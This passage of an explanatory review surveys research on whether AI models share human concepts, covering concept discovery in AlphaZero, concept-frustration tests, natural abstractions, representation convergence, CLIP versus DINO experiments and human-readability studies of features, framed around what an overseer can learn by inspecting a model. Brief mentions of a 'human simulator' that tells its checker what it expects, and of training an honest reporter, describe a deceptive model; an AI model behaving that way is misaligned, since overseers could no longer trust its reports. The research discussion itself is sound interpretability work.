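The researchers kept a vector only if positions that exemplified it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors because patterns from human games could reconstruct them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, or better.

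Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the gain may come from being more willing to consider odd moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

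The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words. They described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warned that any label would oversimplify. Yet the grandmasters seem to have learned from examples alone, so people can learn a concept they have no words for. The experiment can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people could never learn, because the researchers filtered for teachable ones.

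AlphaZero was not trained with language, so it does not show what happens in a model that was. McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network. This result better fits the view that shared concepts come from the world.

### Concept frustration as a test for a missing concept

An overseer who works from a list of named concepts needs to know when the list omits something the model uses. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. The navigator has no concept of depth, yet depth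 changes how the two distances relate.

The test uses three models trained on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model supplies a direction for each named concept, and a sparse autoencoder supplies unlabelled directions. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same task, shows which directions affect the answer. Named concepts *r* and *l* and an unlabelled direction *j* are in frustration when

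$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl})\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

Here *Z* is the similarity between the two named concepts, and each *S* is the similarity between a named concept and the unlabelled direction. Suppose the unlabelled direction has similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the named concepts. Since both concepts resemble the same direction, we expect them to resemble each other, which would make *Z* positive. If *Z* is −0.3, the three are in frustration, with a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest such product over all the unlabelled directions that are in frustration with the pair.

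Ordinary Euclidean similarity can miss the conflict because it counts every direction in activation space equally, including those that don't matter for the task. Take a named concept with direction (1, 3) and an unlabelled direction (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 3 = −2, so they seem opposed. If only the first axis affects the answer, the relevant product is 1 × 1 = 1, and they agree. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight the comparison with the matrix

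$$\bar F=\operatorname{average}\big[p(1-p)\,gg^{\top}\big]$$

where *p* is the classifier's probability for an input and *g* is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise its score fastest. They average over inputs on which the classifier is undecided.

In 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round one, the weighted score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005), while the Euclidean version did not differ reliably between the two (p = 0.12). In 600 further synthetic datasets, the bottleneck model was less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the named ones than when it reinforced them. An ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder.

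They also tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in news headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with sentiment intensity as the hidden concept. The second was using CLIP's image activations to tell gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the hidden concept. In both, naming the hidden concept reduced the frustration between the other two concepts but didn't change the Euclidean score. The evidence is thin, because each p-value was 0.0488 and came from ten overlapping splits of the data. The hidden concepts also had ordinary names, so these results apply to an incomplete list of concepts rather than to a concept that people lack.

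The definition can also miss gaps in the list. If the classifier's score is a linear function of the activations, *g* is the same for every input. Each similarity is then either 1 or −1, and the signs can never conflict. A score of zero under this definition therefore doesn't show that the list is complete. A high score shows that something is missing, but a person still has to work out what it is.

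### People also learn words from finite use

The best reply is that people also learn words from a finite set of examples, which fits endlessly many rules. No child hears "rabbit" applied to every possible animal. Quine accepted this and held that his problem arises even between neighbours who speak the same language. Yet neighbours understand each other well enough to cook from one another's recipes. If people can share meanings despite learning from finite examples, then learning this way doesn't by itself prevent a model from sharing them too.

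How far the reply applies to a model depends on why people end up agreeing. They agree partly because they start out alike. They have similar senses and needs, and children seem to expect a new word to name a whole rabbit rather than its ears. A model lacks this common starting point, but it is trained on far more human language than any child hears, and human categories help it predict that language.

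Models can also use new words in sentences they haven't seen. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, with trained embeddings for the invented words "wug" and "wugs". The model chose "wug" or "wugs" depending on whether the sentence called for a singular or a plural. This shows that it had learned the words' grammar, but not necessarily their meaning.

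Other evidence suggests that models generalize differently from people. Hewitt and colleagues point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality on average.

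People also agree on what words mean because they correct each other. If a friend calls an ice-cream van an ambulance, the mistake soon becomes obvious. An overseer can similarly show a model unusual vehicles to catch an "ambulance" feature that responds to striped vans. Correction doesn't work on a human simulator, which always gives the answer its human checker would give. Conversation also often fails to expose skilled liars, the nearest human equivalent.

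The reply also concerns how a model uses words, whereas an overseer who looks inside the model relies on the names given to its features. Two people can mean the same thing by "rabbit" even though nobody can read their neurons. Similarly, a model could use the word "short" just as we do and still contain a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on it.

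## The view that shared concepts come from the world, with or without words

According to this view, capable learners arrive at similar categories because the world is already divided into them. Trees and dogs would be useful categories for almost any system that has to predict its surroundings, whether or not it has learned their names.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out one version of this view in a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. An abstraction, in his sense, is a short summary of a system that keeps whatever helps to predict things far away from it and drops the rest. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox only needs to know the gear's angle of rotation. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have such summaries, that people's everyday concepts are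 these summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones.

We can expect learners with different goals to form similar concepts because they still need to predict mostly the same things. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's work by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse has to track where the cat is and which way it is moving. It gains nothing from tracking the cat's individual hairs, because noise soon drowns out their effects. The same is true for almost anyone else who interacts with the cat.

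Words play only a small part in this account. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. In a reply to comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth says that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. People who live near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who both have one won't have slightly different ones. A few examples would then be enough to show which concept a word refers to.

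Discreteness doesn't solve the ambulance problem, however, because "patient transport" and "striped van" are distinct concepts rather than slightly different versions of one.

One commenter on Wentworth's post accepted that short summaries are useful but doubted that there is only one good set of them. Another noted that traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars, a method Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding. A third thought "tree" was a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", which probably depends on human instincts and history. That would be a problem for overseers, since many concepts they want to monitor, such as deception, seem closer to "justice" than to "tree".

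Erik and colleagues' review also found mixed evidence from neural networks. Different image networks often develop similar features. But BERT models from separate training runs generalised differently, and small networks trained on the same mathematical task learned different representations even when the data came in the same order.

### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, but they may use different ones. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses. She can be sure exactly when her latent Λ satisfies two conditions:

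$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The first condition, mediation, is that once you know Λ, neither part gives you any more information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out Λ from either part alone, with no uncertainty *H* remaining. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

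The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent also has to explain everything that connects *X₁* and *X₂*. Alice's latent is information that both parts contain, so Bob's latent must contain it too. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either *X₁* or *X₂* as his latent, and Alice's latent would have to be recoverable from whichever he chose.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice as much uncertainty about the result as knowing the second batch does, or about 0.12 bits.

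If a human concept is a natural latent, a model that meets the theorem's assumptions must contain it in some form. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the model an overseer most needs to understand may predict things that people can't. The theorem also doesn't establish how complicated the translation is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that is much of the difficulty in training an honest reporter for the diamond's guard.

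### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both record the same events, so a network that learns from either should represent those events similarly. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

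They gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also showed that convergence would occur in an idealized world. There, a model learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together, and the similarity it assigns to two events *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

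$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If each event occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If every event had exactly one image and one description, these frequencies would be the same for images as for words, and both kinds of model would learn the same similarities. Real images and descriptions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues themselves asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

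To compare real models, they used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. Given *n* images with captions, the vision model finds the *k* images most similar to image *i*, and the language model finds the *k* captions most similar to caption *i*. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

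They used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image and caption. If a lighthouse photograph and its caption shared two of their ten neighbours, that pair would score 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01.

Better language models matched vision models more closely, and among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. The scores for matches between language and vision models were at most 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement. They also found that CLIP models matched language models better than other vision models did. This suggests that training on captions increases the match, although CLIP's training images were also different.

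### What the retests left standing

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a model's width and depth can raise its similarity scores without any real resemblance. Wider models have vectors with more dimensions, and when there are many dimensions and few samples, some measures show similarity even between unrelated sets of vectors. Depth can raise scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky one.

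To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only similarity above a cutoff that the shuffled data rarely exceeded. If the real score were 0.40 and the cutoff 0.30, the corrected score would be (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure compares the overall arrangements of two models, and its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

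Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, a picture's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. When they kept the same queries but enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed strongly. With more cars in the pool, for instance, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make.

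Agreement between vision and language remained stable when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the pool, which is 150,000 neighbours in a pool of 15 million. The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among the newer ones, better scores on reasoning tests did not come with a closer match to DINOv2. That link partly persisted for tests closer to next-word prediction.

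Missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap. Longer descriptions of ImageNet pictures improved the match between vision and language models, but only up to 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues also compared how the models ranked the distances between all pairs of pictures. Vision and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement that vision models had with one another. Within a single class, they reached 77–85%, so the disagreement may not be only about fine detail.

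The claim that still holds is that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange much of what those categories contain differently. An overseer might therefore expect "dog" to carry over from one model to another, but should be less confident about a fine distinction, such as that between patient transport and striped vans.

Similarity also doesn't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If something in an animal's brain responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it is unclear why it should mean "horse" rather than "horse or cow in the dark". Two models could share such a response and match perfectly, and its meaning would still be unclear.

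Shared categories might also come from people rather than the world, since people chose what to photograph and write about. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping internet data alone to produce broad agreement between models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align, but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality.

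Evidence from people is mixed. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs by similarity and, separately, to arrange captions for the same photographs. The two average arrangements correlated at 0.78, so a one-sentence description preserves much of how people group scenes.

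The researchers then compared these judgements with two kinds of vision network that had the same architecture and training images. One learned to predict category labels, and the other learned to predict a language model's vectors for captions. The caption-trained networks matched people's judgements better, which counts against the idea that the images alone determine a network's categories. But labels are words too, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would learn without language.

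### Asking a model without captions about words

The most direct evidence that a model can have nameable features without training on captions comes from Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They ran ImageNet's training images through an ordinary vision model and through CLIP. They then fitted a linear map that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from the other model's vector *f*, choosing the matrix *W* and offset *b* that minimise

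$$\sum_{x}\lVert W^{\top}f(x)+b-f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Fitting the map required no captions or labels. One can then search the other model's images with a phrase such as "red food", as with CLIP.

Self-supervised vision transformers sorted images into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. Most models were better than CLIP at naming colours, though barely better than chance at recognising digits. The failure on digits suggests that the map can't supply information the original model lacks. These models had trained on about 0.3% as many images as CLIP.

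Moayeri and colleagues also used the map to build a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. It scored images for 28 attributes and used those scores alone to classify the images into ten kinds of object, with 93.8% accuracy. A classifier given the true attributes reached 94.5%. They also turned the vectors that three models use to recognise each ImageNet class into single words. People judged the words relevant to the class in 92% to 95% of cases.

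For broad categories, it is partly right that these models already had the concepts and lacked only the words, since a linear map is too simple to construct a complicated category by itself. But people collected ImageNet's photographs to illustrate 1,000 named classes, so even a model that never sees the labels learns from images that human categories helped to select.

The method also says little about how the original model uses the information. For a phrase with text vector *t*, the similarity before rescaling is

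$$t\cdot(W^{\top}f+b)=(Wt)\cdot f+t\cdot b$$

So the method in effect turns a phrase into a probe, the direction *Wt* in the original model's activation space. Like any probe, it can't show that the model relies on the information or that the phrase describes it accurately. If every ambulance in the training images were a striped van, and the original model had only a "striped van" feature, the map could still send that feature to CLIP's "ambulance". Only changing the activation along *Wt* could show whether the model uses that direction as the word suggests.

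### What this view predicts

If shared concepts come from the world, a model trained without language should be almost as easy to read as one trained with it, given equal data and scale. Anyone who thinks language supplies those concepts should expect it to be clearly harder to read. Someone who thinks language supplies only the names might also expect little difference, but only because they expect the names to be unreliable in both models. So if a comparison of CLIP and DINO on the same images finds little difference, someone still has to check the names on unusual inputs to tell the first view from the third.

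## What language changes when the images stay the same

To find out what captions do to a vision model, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they trained on captions. The best-known models with and without captions, CLIP and DINO, also differ in their images and in how long they trained. The original CLIP made 32 passes through 400 million images (12.8 billion in all), while the original DINO made 300 passes through 1.28 million (384 million in all). If CLIP's representation looks more human, the captions might be the reason, but so might 33 times as much training on a far wider variety of pictures.

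### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images

Liu and colleagues removed this confound by training both kinds of model from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned images. Both models had the same architecture and made 20 passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. DINO learned to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, such as different crops.

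The researchers then trained linear probes on each model's representation to classify images. They also attached each model to a language model, trained the pair to answer questions about pictures, and tested it on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Probe: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
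| Probe: Stanford Cars (models of car) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Probe: CUB (species of bird) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Probe: Flowers (kinds of flower) | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Questions: reading text in pictures | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| Questions: documents and charts | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| Questions: general | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Questions: reasoning | 41.2% | 41.5% |

With the images held constant, most of the differences are tiny, except on cars, birds and written text. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps a model make fine distinctions, but DINO did slightly better on flowers, which doesn't fit that conclusion. A more likely explanation is that captions help where people use different names for things that look similar. Two silver saloons can look almost identical in a photograph while their captions name different manufacturers. Flowers often differ in colour and shape, which DINO can pick up from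 the images alone.

Liu and colleagues also searched for pairs of images that one model placed close together (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the other placed far apart (below 0.5). The pairs that only CLIP placed together tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same written words, even when their visual styles differed. The pairs that only DINO placed together tended to share colours and style. These are extreme cases, so they show how the models differ but not how often.

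This difference in grouping may matter more for legibility than the probe scores do. The ImageNet probes extract object categories about equally well from both models. But if a model groups images by colour and style, the top images that people use to name a feature might share a palette rather than an object.

The kind of language supervision made little difference. CLIP averaged 41.4% on the questions. A version with the loss from SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, averaged 40.8%. Another version used a large pretrained language model as its text encoder and averaged 40.5%. The pretrained encoder didn't help on these questions, though we might expect it to if a vision model absorbed abstract concepts from its text encoder, as the idea of inverse grounding suggests.

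An earlier set of models supports the same conclusion. *SLIP* (2021) compared CLIP with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that resembles DINO, on the same 15 million images. Linear classifiers did better with CLIP's representations than with SimCLR's, and best with those of a model trained on the sum of the two losses. Captions and image comparisons therefore seem to teach a model partly different things. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* used these models to predict people's emotional reactions to pictures. The models trained with captions predicted these reactions better than the purely visual ones, even with the same training images and architectures.

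### Training without language on billions of images

The matched models of Liu and colleagues each processed only 200 million images, fewer than the original DINO, so a gap between them might close with more data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used CLIP and DINOv2 to train models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images. They then froze each vision model, connected it to a language model, and tested each pair on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

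CLIP's scores mostly levelled off beyond 3 billion parameters, while DINO's kept rising. DINO could exceed CLIP's average score from 5 billion parameters up. DINO's weakest area was reading text and charts, but the largest DINO model matched CLIP there after processing 8 billion images.

Fan and colleagues trained DINO on subsets of the images that contained more writing, to find out how a model trained without captions had learned to read. Each model in the table below had 2 billion parameters and processed 2 billion images, including repeats if its subset was smaller than that.

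| Model and training images | Text and charts | Average of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1% | 53.0% |
| DINO, all images | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| DINO, only images containing text (50.3% of them) | 33.2% | 53.4% |
| DINO, only charts, tables and documents (1.3% of them) | 40.4% | 53.7% |

So a model can learn to represent writing from pictures of writing, without captions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, which was not trained on the selected images. Language also influenced the training indirectly, because Fan and colleagues used a model trained on both images and text to select those images.

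These results weaken the claim that captions are necessary for reading text in images. They provide less evidence about how DINO organises what it has learned. Because the vision model was frozen, the information must already have been in its representation, but the language model and a small connecting network still had to learn to extract it. Those two networks could have learned to do so whether DINO grouped pictures by object or by colour.

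Fan and colleagues found that DINO's neighbourhoods became more like those of language models as training data grew. They used the same kind of neighbour comparison as Huh and colleagues, and later retests showed that this kind of comparison mostly reflects broad agreement.

### Measuring agreement with people

Most comparisons between models and people use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants see three pictures and pick the odd one out, as in the trial with the fox, the starfish and the cat. About 12,000 people have made 4.7 million of these choices, which cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible trios. Researchers therefore fit a short vector to each object so that the vectors predict people's choices, then use them to estimate how similar people would find any two objects.

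The standard way to compare these estimates with a model is representational similarity analysis. It lists the dissimilarity of every pair of objects, once for people and once for the model, and correlates the two lists. A high correlation can hide a lack of detail. Suppose people's dissimilarities for four objects are those in the middle column, and a model produces those on the right:

| Pair | People | Model |
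|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Car and truck | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog and truck | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wolf and car | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wolf and truck | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The correlation is 0.98, but swapping the dog and the wolf would leave all the model's dissimilarities unchanged, so you can't tell from them which animal is which.

Unsupervised matching is a stricter test, because it hides the objects' identities and tries to recover them from the dissimilarities alone. If *D* holds people's dissimilarities and *D′* the model's, it looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

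$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here Γ*ᵢₖ* is the weight the method gives to matching object *i* in the human data with object *k* in the model. The sum is small when pairs that people find similar are matched with pairs that the model also represents as similar. The matching rate is the share of objects whose largest weight is on the same object in the model. Guessing would match about one object in 1,854, or 0.05%.

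### Which models match people object by object

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to 27 networks, three of them untrained. The standard correlations barely differed between types of training, at about 0.4 for networks trained on class labels and for most self-supervised ones, and about 0.5 for CLIP models.

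The networks differed clearly on matching. The CLIP model that the researchers use as their example of good alignment matched 26.2% of the objects, and two others matched around 20%. Some networks trained on class labels matched about 10%. No self-supervised network did better than chance.

The method searches for a good assignment and can get stuck on a poor one, which may be why several CLIP models also scored at chance. Takahashi and colleagues therefore reported a second figure, the best matching rate the search found for each network. Picking that assignment requires knowing the right answers, but they did this for every network and their simulated chance level allowed for it. On this measure, most networks trained with captions or labels scored around 10% or more, while the best self-supervised network reached 1.46%.

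Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the networks differed in architecture and training images, but two comparisons within their results strengthen the case that language matters. The self-supervised network that reached 1.46% had trained on a billion images, whereas one of the best CLIP models had trained on only 12 million, so the number of images can't explain the gap. Some of the self-supervised networks also had a second version that was trained further on ImageNet's class labels. The architecture and images were the same, but the matching rate rose from chance to about 10%. Labels can therefore produce part of the effect without any sentences.

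The results for broad categories are more mixed. Takahashi and colleagues counted how often an object was assigned to the correct one of 20 categories, such as animals or tools. The best CLIP models managed about 50%, where chance was about 15%. Self-supervised networks scored at chance on their main assignments, though several reached about 25% on their best ones. But when the researchers clustered each network's representations, the clusters from most self-supervised networks fitted human categories nearly as well as those from networks trained on labels. The self-supervised networks may have had similar groups of objects but placed the groups differently relative to one another, which would make them hard to match.

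The task may also favour models trained with language. Takahashi and colleagues argue that choosing the odd one out encourages people to think about what things are rather than what they look like. If people had been asked which two pictures looked most alike, a model that groups by colour might have done better.

### Eight categories that beat CLIP

A network can score higher than CLIP on the standard measure after learning far less. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) replaced ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a few very broad ones. They ran the images through an existing network and found the direction along which its representations varied most. They split the images at the median along that direction to get two classes, then split them again along the direction with the next most variation, and so on.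 Three splits give eight possible classes, each with a three-digit code. For example, an image above the median on the first and third directions and below it on the second has the code 101.

They then trained new networks from scratch to predict these classes. A label with eight values carries at most three bits, compared with about ten for a label with 1,000. Yet a small network trained on eight classes matched the THINGS judgements more closely than every pretrained model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. Even with only 10,000 training images, networks trained on broad classes did better than one trained on 1,000 classes and about a million images.

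This result doesn't show that language is unnecessary. The eight classes that beat CLIP came from CLIP's own representation of the images, so what CLIP had learned from captions could have shaped them. But training on classes derived from AlexNet, an older classifier trained without captions, also beat training on 1,000 classes, and classes derived from DINOv3 showed similar general trends.

Mehta and Bonner also hand-built eight classes from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these classes led to better agreement with brain activity than training on the 1,000 classes, though not as good as with the classes from CLIP. So this kind of agreement doesn't require captions. The eight classes still involve language supervision, since a language model assigned ImageNet's categories to them by name and people checked the assignments. Some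 meaningful grouping does seem to be necessary, because classes based on raw pixels led to poor agreement.

The result also shows a weakness in representational similarity analysis, the measure Mehta and Bonner used. A network can score well on it by separating animals, food and vehicles. They found that the eight-class network beat the 1,000-class one for 82% of individual objects, but each of those scores compares an object with all the others, so broad categories still count for a lot. A network that has learned to separate eight groups might not distinguish a dog from a wolf. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine-grained recognition must require learning beyond a few broad distinctions.

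### Evidence from the brain

Models trained with captions also predict activity in people's higher visual areas well, so some researchers have suggested that language shapes human vision. If it does, a model trained without language might lack something that people's visual categories contain.

Controlled comparisons make the advantage look smaller. Takahashi and colleagues cite a large 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues, in which networks trained in different ways resembled human visual representations to a similar degree. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another comparison, in which Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP-style model and a self-supervised one on the same images. CLIP's advantage shrank and remained mostly in brain areas that respond to bodies and faces. Chen and colleagues also cite a finding by Conwell's group that models trained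 only on text predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques about as well as vision models did. Macaques have no language, so a language model's success at predicting brain activity can't by itself show that language shaped the brain.

Chen and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in 33 stroke patients. They measured the condition of the nerve fibres that connect the left visual cortex to the left angular gyrus, an area involved in language. In patients with more damage to this connection, CLIP explained activity in the visual cortex less well, and MoCo, a self-supervised model, explained it better. The correlation between the condition of the connection and the model's distinctive contribution was 0.41 for CLIP and −0.50 for MoCo. The matching connection on the right side showed no such relationship.

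This is the best evidence here that language affects what the visual cortex represents, though it comes from a small group of patients looking at pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables. The models had also trained on different data, so it's hard to say which property of CLIP the damage affected. But differences in training data alone wouldn't explain why the fit depends on this particular connection.

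In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception in the Human Brain?*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) had several AI models caption 906 photographs that eight people had viewed in a scanner. They then turned the captions into vectors with language models that had never trained on images. The best of these vectors predicted activity in brain areas for faces, bodies and places almost as well as vision models did. Language models built to represent the meaning of whole passages did better than those trained only to predict text.

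Bavaresco and colleagues also used similarity judgements from the same eight people, who had arranged 100 of the photographs by how alike they were. Some of the caption vectors matched these judgements better than any of the vision models did, including CLIP. An accurate description of a scene may capture most of what people use to compare scenes. Consistent with this, Simkova and colleagues found that people's similarity judgements of pictures and of captions corresponded to brain activity in much the same visual areas, with peak correlations of 0.363 for pictures and 0.353 for captions.

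It is less clear how much a caption's sentence structure matters, beyond the concepts it mentions. According to *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization during scene perception*, a language model's match with visual cortex depends mostly on those concepts and much less on how the sentence combines them. The match at a language model's first layer, before much processing, almost perfectly predicted the level that later layers reached (correlation 0.97). But Bavaresco and colleagues give sentence structure a larger role, because they found that predictions peaked in later layers, after the point where researchers think abstract meaning emerges. If a list of concepts is enough, much of the agreement between text and the brain comes from both recording what is in the picture, which a vision model could learn to do without captions.

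### Named distinctions rather than general human-likeness

Captions seem to add particular distinctions to a vision model rather than make it more human-like in general. They help most where people use different names for things that look alike, as with cars. They also help small models read text, but larger models can learn to do this from the images alone. Without captions or labels, models still form many of the broad categories people use, which fits the view that shared concepts come from the world.

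The object-by-object match with people is the best evidence for a wider effect, but class labels account for part of that match. The 27 networks didn't include language-free models as large as those of Fan and colleagues, so scale might still close this gap as it did for reading.

For an overseer, a model's overall similarity to people is therefore a poor guide to whether it shares a particular concept. If a network with eight broad classes can outscore CLIP, a high score doesn't show that a model separates ambulances from other striped vans. CLIP's large advantage on cars doesn't show what it learned about them either. CLIP is also better at reading text, so it might recognise some cars by the lettering on their badges. Testing it on photographs with the badges removed or swapped would show whether it does.

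## Whether people can read the features of language-trained vision models

A model can group objects much as people do and still have features that nobody can make sense of. Researchers measure how readable the features are by showing them to people and testing what those people understood. The methods come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on what someone is shown.

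### Picking one of two pictures

The early tests used a forced choice. Participants saw some images that activated a neuron strongly and some that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this task to test people on 80 features from each of nine vision models, and concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily easier to interpret.

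Colin and colleagues noticed that people can do well on this task without understanding the feature. In one trial, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron does not detect corn. A participant can then rule out the new picture that shows corn and choose the other one without knowing what the neuron does respond to.

To measure how much elimination helps, they repeated the task for two of the nine models with nearly useless examples. Instead of the images that activated a feature most, participants saw images from the middle of its ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into square patches and computes activations for each patch).

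Elimination helps more with some models than with others, so the raw scores can rank models in the wrong order. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The ranking reverses when each model is compared with its new baseline, because ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 scores 26–27 points above.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong picture. They compared six vision transformers, all about the same size except the smaller ViT-S. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on class labels, CLIP and SigLIP on captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the attention checks.

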